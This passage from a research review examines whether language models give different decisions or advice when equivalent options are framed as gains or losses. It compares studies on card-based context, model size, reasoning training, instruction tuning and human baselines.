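| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |

Chandramouli and Gernand decided in a written plan that a gap of up to 10 points would matter little in practice. To pass, a model's whole 95% confidence interval had to lie between −10 and +10 points. They wrote the plan after an initial 360 runs but before the other 11,160, so they could not have chosen the threshold to suit most of the results. Of the 18 results with cards, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two passed. The threshold is still a judgment. With a limit of 5 points no result would have passed, and with 15 points six would have.

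The cards seem to have helped most models, but the experiment can't show that they made any model less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, such as delays, unknown side effects and wider damage if it failed. With cards, the models chose the safe option at least 96% of the time in the gain frame, so any further push toward safety could show up only in the loss frame, where it would shrink the gap even if the models remained just as sensitive to wording. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, so a model that opened the right ones saw both frames.

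The prompt format also changed when cards were added. Without cards, a model read the scenario and answered immediately. With cards, it first selected which ones to read, then read them and answered. This extra step may explain some of the drop in the gap from no cards to two. The format was the same for two and four cards, and from two to four the gap shrank in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

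The mirrored scenarios and paraphrases showed how much the gap depends on the exact text. With cards, nearly all of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak scenario containing the words "400 people will die for certain". That scenario closely resembles the disease problem, so the models may have been following a familiar pattern or reacting to the mention of deaths. Without cards, rewording a scenario within the same frame changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

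Two features of the prompts make the gaps of 27 to 79 points hard to interpret. The sure options stated only half of the outcome, which seems to account for much of the classic effect in people. The prompts also described the models as participants in a decision-making study. Bose's results suggest that even this hint could affect the models' choices, although the prompts did not mention framing.

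### Can we compare runs with people?

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios and the cards to 198 students at Penn State. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of gain decisions and 49% of loss decisions, a difference of 19 points before rounding. The difference was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four, but both figures were too imprecise to show whether a gap remained.

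The students saw no mirrored scenarios, and the two gain scenarios always came first, so the 19-point gap could partly reflect the topics or the order. Students also decided how many cards to open. They opened all four in 54% of gain decisions but only 34% of the later loss decisions, perhaps because they were tired. The results can't show that reading cards reduced framing in people. Chandramouli and Gernand do not compare the size of the students' gap with those of the models.

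Even if the scenarios were identical, percentages for people and for a model would measure different things. If 60% choose the safe option, that is a share of different people in a human study, but a share of repeated runs of one system in a model study. When support among people falls from 100% to 50%, half of them may be unaffected by the wording. When a model shows the same drop on one question, the wording has affected every run, because all the runs come from the same system with the same probabilities.

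Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against treating runs as participants. Another thousand runs of GPT-4.1 would measure the gap more precisely for those four scenarios, but would provide little evidence about new scenarios and none about other models. Runs also tend to vary less than people do, so a modest shift in a model's answers can produce a very large Cohen's d.

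Substituting repeated runs of one model for a group of people can be misleading, as an example in Bose's study shows. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose asked a model to guess how many others agreed with it, but the "others" were further runs of the same model. Those runs agreed with one another far more than people would, so the model seemed to underestimate.

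A fair comparison would give people and models the same text, answer format and random ordering, and would cover many topics, each in both frames. People would answer each version more than once, far enough apart to forget their earlier answers, to measure how much their answers vary when the wording stays the same. Researchers could then compare one model's runs with one person's repeated answers, and a varied set of models with a group of people. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) did part of this by running personality tests 100 times on each model, for comparison with how consistently people answer when retested.

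Until such studies exist, only the framing gap allows even a rough comparison between models and the doctors and judges. They mostly answered each question once, in one frame, so nobody knows how often they would change category. A model that changes category in 30% of cases is not necessarily worse than doctors with a 17-point framing gap, because shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out among the doctors.

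For someone seeking advice, the gap does have the same practical meaning whether they consult a randomly chosen doctor or run a model once. It is how much the wording changes their chance of getting a particular recommendation. But a second doctor may be someone the wording doesn't affect, while a second run of the same model is subject to the same influence as the first.

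## Are larger models less sensitive to framing?

Larger models are usually less easily misled by framing when a question has a right answer. When the choice depends on preferences, size doesn't reliably help, and one large study found that bigger models more often made the choices people typically make. The most useful evidence comes from comparing small and large models in the same family.

### Beliefs and preferences

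In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models sixteen classic questions from psychology. They chose a large model, a smaller model of the same generation and a large model from the previous generation in each of four families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama). Each model answered each question 100 times.

Ten questions tested beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. The other six tested preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble. Bini and colleagues classified each answer as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are) or neither.

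The larger model was more rational on questions about beliefs but more human-like on questions about preferences. On beliefs, the large Gemini 1.5 Pro was rational on all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. On preferences, the large Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. Haiku was mostly rational on its other three questions, but Opus was not mostly rational on any of the six.

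Bini and colleagues then estimated how many percentage points a model's size and generation added to or subtracted from the chance of each kind of answer, after allowing for differences between model families.

| Comparison | Questions | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model against small | Preferences | −33 (p < 0.01) | +22 (not significant) |
| Large model against small | Beliefs | +24 (p < 0.01) | −16 (p < 0.05) |
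| Newer model against older | Preferences | −23 (p < 0.05) | +27 (p < 0.05) |
| Newer model against older | Beliefs | +41 (p < 0.01) | −33 (p < 0.01) |

The fall in rational answers about preferences is clearer than the rise in human-like ones. Some of the larger models' answers were therefore irrational in ways that people's usually aren't. The preference results are also less certain than the p-values suggest, because the usual standard errors tend to be too small when there are only six questions.

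Bini and colleagues found what they consider the same split in two tasks with charts. In the first, models forecast a random series, and the larger ones made more accurate short-term forecasts. In the second, models saw a stock's price chart and decided how much to invest. People in the original experiment invested more when the most eye-catching days on the chart were good ones. The larger models' investments were closer to this human pattern, which Bini and colleagues count as less rational.

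But the smaller models had mostly done the opposite of people and invested less in such stocks. On five of the six measures (two for each of three families), the larger model's reaction was closer to zero than the smaller one's. For Gemini, one coefficient was −0.030 in the smaller model and about −0.008 in the larger. If the question is how much a chart's appearance changes the decision, these results mostly favor the larger models.

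### The same $1,500

Only one of the six preference questions directly tests description invariance. It comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory. In the gain version, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the loss version, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

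| Choice | Total in the gain version | Total in the loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 1,000 + 500 = $1,500 | 2,000 − 500 = $1,500 |
| Gamble, good result | 1,000 + 1,000 = $2,000 | 2,000 − 0 = $2,000 |
| Gamble, bad result | 1,000 + 0 = $1,000 | 2,000 − 1,000 = $1,000 |

The two versions offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure gain but gamble to avoid the sure loss. Prospect theory predicts this if they treat the initial payment as already theirs. With the value function fitted in 1992, a sure gain of $500 is worth about 237 units and the gamble about 218. A sure loss of $500 is worth about −534 units and the gamble about −491.

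GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the human pattern in all 100 of their runs, so each had a framing gap of 100 points. Llama 3 70B chose the sure option in both versions every time, so its gap was zero. These extreme gaps partly reflect how little a model's answers vary between runs, and a single question can't show how these models would respond to other equivalent descriptions.

Bini and colleagues put both versions in the same prompt, so three of the four models contradicted themselves with both descriptions available. However, the prompt discouraged comparison by telling the model to treat the versions as completely separate. The numbers came from a famous paper, and larger models may recall and reproduce its results better, as gpt-oss-120B seemed to do when a prompt named the disease experiment. Bini and colleagues suggest another cause, that developers train their most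 advanced models more heavily on human preferences, but they did not test it.

Bini and colleagues' estimates don't show how model size affected answers to this question, because they pool it with five others on topics such as impatience and dislike of unknown odds. Their scoring also requires more than description invariance. A model that gambles in both versions is consistent, but they put its answer in the "neither" group because they define the rational choice here as the cautious one.

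The models' sizes are also uncertain because the developers of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini did not publish parameter counts for most of them. The study relies on unofficial estimates, such as one trillion for Claude 3 Opus and 20 billion for Claude 3 Haiku. It treats GPT-4o as a smaller GPT-4, but GPT-4o came out a year later and scored slightly higher on a standard test of knowledge. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro (a method called distillation), so those two also differ in how they learned.

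Of the twelve models, only the two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, share a similar design and training data, which makes them the cleanest comparison of size. The larger one showed no framing effect on the paired gambles, so greater size can't have increased the effect in this comparison. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier.

### When the frame hides a right answer

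In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million answers. One of their framing questions offers a choice between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, because 11% mortality means 89% survival, but the word "success" makes the second sound better. The question tests whether a model can convert one frame into the other, but not whether it would give the same answer if the same surgeon's record were reworded.

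The score is the share of answers that did not show the bias, so higher is better. These are the framing scores for six model families, with each model's size in billions of parameters (B).

| Family | Framing score, from smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.30 (0.5B), 0.13 (1.5B), 0.35 (3B), 0.36 (7B), 0.37 (14B), 0.60 (32B), 0.56 (72B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.42 (8B), 0.59 (70B) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.29 (2B), 0.16 (9B), 0.41 (27B) |
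| Gemma 3 | 0.49 (1B), 0.32 (4B), 0.43 (12B) |
| Falcon 3 | 0.47 (3B), 0.36 (7B), 0.46 (10B) |
| OLMo 2 | 0.26 (7B), 0.53 (13B) |

In four of the six families, the largest model clearly did better than the smallest. But the gains were uneven, and in Qwen2.5 they stopped at 32 billion parameters. Knipper and colleagues found the same leveling off across all eight biases combined. Their main figure for the effect of size, 39.5%, is hard to use because they describe it in the abstract as the share of cases in which size can reduce bias and in the conclusion as the largest reduction.

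Training mattered at least as much as size. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.70, while Llama 3.1 70B, with the same number of parameters, scored 0.59. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 0.79, well above the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Models with reasoning training tended to do better still for their size.

In four model families, the score fell before it rose as model size increased. The smallest models may barely use the wording, while slightly larger ones have learned that "success" sounds good but can't reliably do the subtraction. The scoring may exaggerate the dip because it counts irrelevant answers as unbiased, which raises the scores of models that don't follow the question.

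Other abilities have dipped in this way. In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One task asked whether a bet had been a good decision, and larger models increasingly judged it by its result instead of the odds. Researchers at Google later ran eleven of the tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, and on six of them performance fell at first and then recovered. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 no longer had the problem with bets. None of the eleven tasks compared equivalent descriptions, but they show that a decline between two model sizes may not continue at larger ones.

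Knipper and colleagues also included preference questions, and their results on these seem to contradict those of Bini and colleagues. One question offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble that could win 200 coins or lose 50 and is worth 150 on average. On such questions, Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.51 at 8 billion parameters to 0.65 at 70 billion. But Knipper and colleagues count the sure coins as the biased choice, whereas Bini and colleagues count caution in the paired gambles as rational. Whether larger models become "more rational" about risk therefore depends partly on which answer the researchers call rational. Description invariance avoids this problem because it only requires the answers to match across wordings.

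### One decision in two frames

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, came closer to testing invariance. They gave 20 models two versions of the same management decision in separate calls and compared the answers, using 1,000 pairs for each of 30 biases. A score of 0 means no bias on average, and 1 is the maximum. In the usual form of the score, answers of 6 and 3 on a seven-point scale give (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5.

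The average framing score was 0.41, and a program that answered at random scored 0.01. Within families, size had no consistent effect:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.44 (9B) | 0.35 (27B) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.47 (Flash) | 0.38 (Pro) |
| Mistral | 0.51 (Small) | 0.47 (Large) |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 (mini) | 0.48 (full) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.53 (8B) | 0.46 (70B), 0.55 (405B) |

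The Llama 3.1 models cover the widest range of known sizes. The largest has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, yet their scores are almost the same. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, had the lowest framing score, 0.10. This is weak evidence that small models resist framing, because Llama 3.2 1B failed to choose an option a third of the time across all the tests, and a model that doesn't understand the question can appear as unbiased as the random program.

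Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, asked instead whether models respond to framing as people do. Their dataset, WildFrame, contains 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews, each with an added clause of the opposite sentiment. One of their illustrations is "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way". Five people judged whether each statement was positive or negative overall, and Lior and colleagues compared these judgments with those of eleven models.

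The models' answers became more like people's with size in the Llama and Mistral families, but less so in Gemma. The correlation also rose with each newer GPT model, from 0.52 for GPT-3.5 to 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. These results provide little evidence about description invariance, since losing all one's friends is a new fact that a sensible reader should take into account. The comparisons also don't isolate size well, because the two Llama models came from different releases and the larger Mistral models have a different design from the smallest.

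Gemma 2 is the best comparison in WildFrame, and all three studies that tested it at 9 and 27 billion parameters had consistent results. The larger model was better at choosing between differently framed options, changed its management decisions less and responded less like people to the added clauses. These results suggest that greater size can reduce sensitivity to framing in some model families, although a much larger increase in size did not reduce it in Llama 3.1.

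### A vote on survival

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested the most models, 82 from 11 families. Each model had to imagine being a person voting for option A or B. Everyone who chose A would survive, but those who chose B would die unless enough other people also chose it.

One version began by saying that choosing A was safe and choosing B was dangerous. The other explained what would happen if most people chose A and what would happen if most chose B, in which case everyone would survive. Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second, a gap of 64.5 points. Leaving out refusals and other unusable answers widens the gap to about 72 points.

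The versions are not quite equivalent. The first states that choosing A guarantees survival, while the second only implies it. They also differ on what happens in an exact tie. Some of the shift may come from these omissions, as incomplete options enlarge the effect in the disease problem. But a model that worked through the rules would still identify A as safe in both versions.

The gap ranged from 10 points for DeepSeek to 100 for Mistral, with GPT at 62, Claude at 71 and Llama at 85. Wang and Zhang pooled models of all sizes within each family, so these results show that the effect persists in many recent models but not whether larger ones are less sensitive to it. They included only three DeepSeek models, too few to attribute the small gap to how DeepSeek trains its models. The gap was also much smaller when a model's reasoning was switched on and visible, though the models with and without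 it were not matched.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models for a broader kind of consistency, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across the variants and repeated attempts. Among all 18 models, the gap between being right at least once and being right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

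This measures much more than framing, because the variants can change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved reading images. Ordinary slips may also explain much of the drop. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four variants right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), even if the changes between variants had no effect on it.

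OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%. None of the five framing studies tested a model of that generation, and those with the clearest size comparisons used models from 2024 and early 2025. So their results can't establish how the strongest models of late 2026 respond to equivalent descriptions worded differently.

| Study | What varied | Was size isolated? | Direction found |
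|---|---|---|---|
| Bini and colleagues | Size and generation, 12 models | Only in Llama 3 | Larger and newer models less rational on preferences overall; effect of size on the framing question unclear |
| Knipper and colleagues | Size, generation and training, 45 models | Fairly well within open families | Larger models usually better at seeing through a frame, with dips and a plateau |
| Malberg and colleagues | Size and family, 20 models | Fairly well in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | Mixed: less framing in Gemma 2, no trend in Llama 3.1 |
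| Lior and colleagues | Size and generation, 11 models | Only in Gemma 2 | More like people in Llama and Mistral, less in Gemma |
| Wang and Zhang | Wording and family, 82 models | No | Large shift in nearly every family; nothing on size |
| Kelly and colleagues | Question variants and repeated attempts, 18 models | No | Consistency well below single-try accuracy; wider than framing |

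## Does training models to reason make them less sensitive?

Reasoning models are much less sensitive to wording than conversational models when they choose between simple gambles with stated odds. This advantage seems to disappear when the choice comes with a story and the value of each outcome isn't stated. Some researchers also suspect that tuning a pretrained model to be a helpful chatbot makes it more sensitive to wording.

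### Three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 American adults the same three choices. The amounts were prizes in the gain versions and losses in the loss versions.

| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

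One option in each pair is always better on average, so anyone can answer all three questions by multiplying each amount by its probability. Ge and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of an imaginary agent who does this. They also swapped the order of the options and varied whether they asked for an explanation. Each model answered each of the 324 versions of the questions ten times.

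Among the leading models, the choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of the calculating agent. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational, and 0.14 for people. Changing the frame or the order of the options had little effect on the reasoning models and a large effect on the conversational ones.

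People also appeared less sensitive to the frame than the conversational models, but the study's frame-consistency formula inflates people's scores. It rewards the choices that prospect theory predicts, and it gives a perfect score to a group that splits evenly in both frames, because 1 − |0.5 − (1 − 0.5)| = 1. People's answers were much more evenly split than the models'. The reasoning models' high scores are more convincing because these models also tended to pick the better option in each frame, which neither following prospect theory nor splitting evenly would produce.

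Even so, losing $3,500 is a different event from winning it, so the study doesn't test description invariance directly. It shows that reasoning models tend to choose the option with the better average result. A model that does this will also make the same choice under strictly equivalent descriptions, unless the options have equal averages.

### What the open models add

GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 differ in many ways besides reasoning. Ge and colleagues therefore compared open models that come in a conversational and a reasoning version: two pairs from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and one from Olmo, which the Allen Institute for AI develops. They fitted each model's choices with a formula that turns the difference in value between two options into a probability:

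P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u is the value of an option and β is decisiveness. When β is near 0, the model chooses almost at random. If A is better by 0.01 units, a model with a β of 57 chooses it 64% of the time, and one with a β of 1,000 chooses it practically always. These are the values for gambles with stated odds, which Ge and colleagues limited to between 0.01 and 1,000:

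| Pair | Conversational: gains | Conversational: losses | Reasoning: gains | Reasoning: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 57 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 56 | 0.01 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 215 | 121 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both conversational Qwen models chose almost at random when they faced losses, while their reasoning versions chose decisively in both frames. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference between the two groups. Comparing each model with its reasoning version gives good evidence for this, but it can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of its most obvious result, working through the problem before answering.

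Olmo's developers also published versions saved partway through training. The reasoning and conversational models already differed after the first stage of tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Later stages, which trained the models on preferences between answers and then rewarded checkable ones, had no systematic effect. The developers had built the conversational model from the reasoning model's first-stage version, which had a β of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses. After training on conversational examples, β fell to 309 for gains and 130 for losses. Learning to answer in a conversational style may therefore have made the model less steady, at least on these gambles.

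The effect of size was less clear. Larger models generally resembled both people and the calculating agent more closely than smaller ones did. But the 7- and 32-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Olmo both chose almost perfectly when given the odds, so size could make little difference there. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model also came closer to both people and the agent than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a leading commercial model.

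### When the odds are missing

In another part of the study, Ge and colleagues replaced the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past results from each gamble. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed their choices only a little, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed somewhat more. The conversational models moved much further from the calculating agent, while people moved slightly toward it.

Decisiveness fell more in most of the open reasoning models than in the leading ones. In the mathematical version of Qwen2.5, it fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to less than 1 for losses, although the larger Qwen3 reasoning model stayed above 580 for both. The drop was generally smaller in the larger open models. Some of the drop may not reflect errors, because with only 20 results from each gamble, a 34% chance of 96 will look better than a 33% chance of 100 about half the time. A model could therefore read the list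 correctly and still choose the option with the lower true average.

Asking models for mathematics was less effective than training them in it. Most models came closer to the agent when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often worked less well. The prompts asked for a letter "plus" an explanation, so a model could give its answer before doing any calculation.

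### Arithmetic with a misleading word

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, tested whether single words can pull models away from a correct answer. Their benchmark, MathComp, contains 300 pairs of short word problems about how much two people spend, walk or work. The model calculates both totals and says whether the second person's is "more", "less" or "equal". Each problem comes in 14 versions, most of which put one of those three words into a question or a passing remark. The measure of drift toward a word such as "more" is:

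drift = (wrong answers of "more") / (questions where "more" is wrong)

Without a cue, drift toward "more" ranged from 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model when the question came first. Adding a cue word usually pushed wrong answers further toward that word. The larger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stayed at or below 55% except after an indirect remark containing "equal", while the smaller models often exceeded 90%.

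These figures come from one-word answers. When Shafiei and colleagues let the models reason in free text, most drift rates fell below 30%. The improvement was smaller when the models had to put their reasoning and answer into a fixed data format. Some of the errors in that format were superficial. A model would correctly find that the second person spent more, then report that the first person spent "less", which counted as wrong.

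MathComp shows that wording can affect a model's response even when the question has a right answer, and that working through the problem reduces this effect. But Shafiei and colleagues changed only the prompt and the answer format, and they report no results for models using a trained reasoning mode.

### Reasoning inside a story

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) found a much less favorable result for reasoning. Payne gave five models seven scenarios, each with three options: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points. Each option averages half a point, so calculating the average can't settle the choice.

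Payne scored the safe option 0, the middle one 1 and the riskiest 2. The framing effect is the average score in the loss frame minus the average in the gain frame, so a positive number means the model took more risk in the loss frame. Each figure below compares 25 runs per frame, excluding a few unusable answers. The last two columns show a reasoning model and a conversational model from OpenAI.

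| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.80 | +1.68 | +1.64 | +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.64 | +0.56 | +0.27 | +0.43 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.28 | +0.23 |
| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 | +0.08 | −0.20 |
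| Career change | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.48 | −0.37 |

The two Claude columns are the most useful because they compare the same model with reasoning off and on. Ignoring direction, the average shift across the seven scenarios is 0.57 in both columns.

Payne's claim that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones doesn't hold as a general rule. The championship game, a civilian scenario, had by far the largest effect, and framing shifted the career choice more than the border dispute on average, though in the opposite direction. The effects in the military confrontations were more consistent in direction. All five models took more risk in the loss frame of both the maritime crisis and the English version of the border dispute, whereas the civilian scenarios pushed them in different directions.

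The gain and loss versions also differed in their facts. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and preventing another half point would hardly help. A good coach might well play safe when tied and gamble when 15 points behind. The military stories are more alike, but one describes the occupied land as rightfully the country's own and the other describes a chance to extend its control. Many of these shifts could therefore be reasonable responses to different situations, and better reasoning need not remove them.

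Payne also wrote versions in mathematical notation with no story. GPT-4o and o3 treated the options as equally good in both frames in nearly every run, and when Payne made them choose, they always took the certain option. The framing effect vanished, but the notation seems to have removed both the story and the uncertainty about how much the outcomes are worth. The stories never specified this, whereas in the working that Payne quotes, o3 uses a value function, V(Δ) = Δ, in which each point gained is worth exactly as much as the last.

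### Does tuning add to the problem?

Bini and colleagues suggested that training on human preferences might explain why larger models gave more human-like answers to preference questions, but they didn't test the idea. Earlier, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with versions tuned on instructions or human feedback. It didn't test gain and loss frames, and its closest test was of the certainty effect, people's tendency to give extra weight to a guaranteed outcome.

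Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. When both probabilities are divided by four, many of the same people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Expected utility theory requires people who choose the $3,000 option in the first pair to choose it in the second. The second pair offers different gambles, not the first pair reworded, so switching violates the cancellation rule rather than description invariance.

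The score is the increase in the share choosing $3,000 when that amount becomes certain. It was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for a version tuned on instructions and 0.67 for one also trained with human feedback. In Mistral, a smaller open model, instruction tuning raised it from 0.03 to 0.29. The low scores before tuning are hard to interpret. In another test, the original GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, and a model that ignores what the options say will show no bias about their content. The untuned Mistral reached 0.31 when its prompt included a few unrelated sample questions, so the tendency was apparently present before tuning but didn't appear until the model could follow the format.

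Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, followed this up by tuning two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination. They measured 32 biases, including framing. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how neatly the models fall into groups, grouping them by base scored 0.10 and by instruction data 0.03. Pretraining mattered more, but both scores are low, so it did not explain most of the differences. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

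This makes it unlikely that instruction tuning is the main source of these biases, although framing could behave differently from the other 31 biases. Tuning also doesn't always push a model toward human errors. It raised the certainty effect score from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 but lowered it from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo.

The best evidence that tuning can create a sensitivity to wording comes from moral questions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. A question such as "Should I report my colleague?" can also be worded as "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", so consistent advice requires a yes to one and a no to the other. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 leaned toward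 "no" whichever way the question was asked, so rephrasing it could reverse their advice, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The models also favored inaction more strongly than people did. Their bias toward "no" persisted when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent forms and when they used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases, but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Since Centaur was also tuned, tuning alone doesn't explain the biases. Something in the chatbot training probably caused them, but that training combines instructions with human preferences, and the comparison doesn't show which is responsible.

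Answer format could also explain some of these effects. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that just changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral answers. A preference for the word "no" may reflect a habit in how models answer rather than a view about the dilemma, but it would still mislead someone asking for advice.

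The suspicion about training on human preferences in particular remains unproven. The Olmo models allow the most direct test, because their developers saved versions from before and after preference training, and the training made no systematic difference. But those models chose between gambles that arithmetic could settle. None of these studies isolated the effect of preference training on answers to moral questions, where the chatbot version of Llama went wrong.

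### Calculation or judgment?

Reasoning may help more when a problem reduces to a calculation than when it calls for a judgment and nobody has stated how much each outcome is worth. This could reconcile most of these results. In the disease problem, a model can work out that both programs save 200 people on average, but it still has to choose between them, and the wording may influence that choice. In Payne's transcripts of the maritime crisis, o3 correctly found that all three options had the same average, but it chose to deploy naval forces in the loss frame, citing deterrence, and to negotiate in the gain frame, citing the lack of risk.

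The results on gambles fit this explanation well, since reasoning models did best where one option had the better average outcome. The MathComp results fit it too, because working through the sums removed much of the drift. Wang and Zhang found a large shift in votes on survival, which was also smaller in models with visible reasoning, and in those votes the rules made one option safe.

Other results fit this explanation less well. GPT-4o has no reasoning training, yet it showed no framing effect in Payne's mathematical versions, so stating the values may be enough to remove the effect when the sums are easy. Several open reasoning models were bad at averaging a list of past results, which is also a calculation, so the explanation can hold only for calculations that a model actually carries out. The main evidence that reasoning fails on judgments comes from Payne's stories, whose frames were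 not equivalent.

Judgments also don't logically have to depend on wording. A model could restate both "400 people will die" and the gain version as "200 live and 400 die" before weighing anything. It would then judge the same description both times, even with no stated values. If reasoning training encourages this habit, it should reduce framing effects in judgments as well.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by using strictly equivalent gain and loss versions of many new problems. Half of the prompts would state the goal, for example to maximize the expected number of survivors, and half would leave it open. Each problem would appear both as bare numbers and inside a story, and one option would always have the better average, so that the stated goal determined an answer. The same model would answer every version with its reasoning off and on. The quantity to compare is:

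benefit of reasoning = |framing gap with reasoning off| − |framing gap with reasoning on|

If the explanation is right, the benefit should be large when the prompt states the goal and small when it doesn't, with or without a story. If models mainly use reasoning to restate the problem, the benefit should be similar in both cases. If the story is what matters, a gap should remain in the story versions even when the prompt states the goal. The arithmetic would have to be hard enough for the model to make mistakes with reasoning off. Otherwise, as with GPT-4o and Payne's notation, there would be no gap for reasoning to close.

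## Does a model's advice change when a probability is restated?

Zhang and colleagues found that restating a probability changed the advice of seven recent language models in about a third of cases, though it rarely changed a yes to a no. They compared strictly equivalent gain and loss versions of high-stakes decisions. Other recent studies of medical advice have mostly changed something besides the wording, such as what the patient believes or how frightened the patient sounds.

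### One treatment in two frames

In one scenario, a patient is considering a treatment that a doctor recommended for a chronic condition. In the gain frame, the patient writes that the treatment has a 60% chance of leading to a positive health outcome. In the loss frame, the patient writes that it has a 40% chance of not leading to one. Both messages end with "What should I do?" The model must answer yes, no or uncertain, rate the risk and its own confidence from 1 to 5, and add a brief explanation.

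The two messages are strictly equivalent, and their wording comes from a template. Neither describes how bad a failure would be or what would happen without the treatment, so a model has to guess. These gaps make "uncertain" a sensible answer, but they are the same in both frames, so they don't justify different answers.

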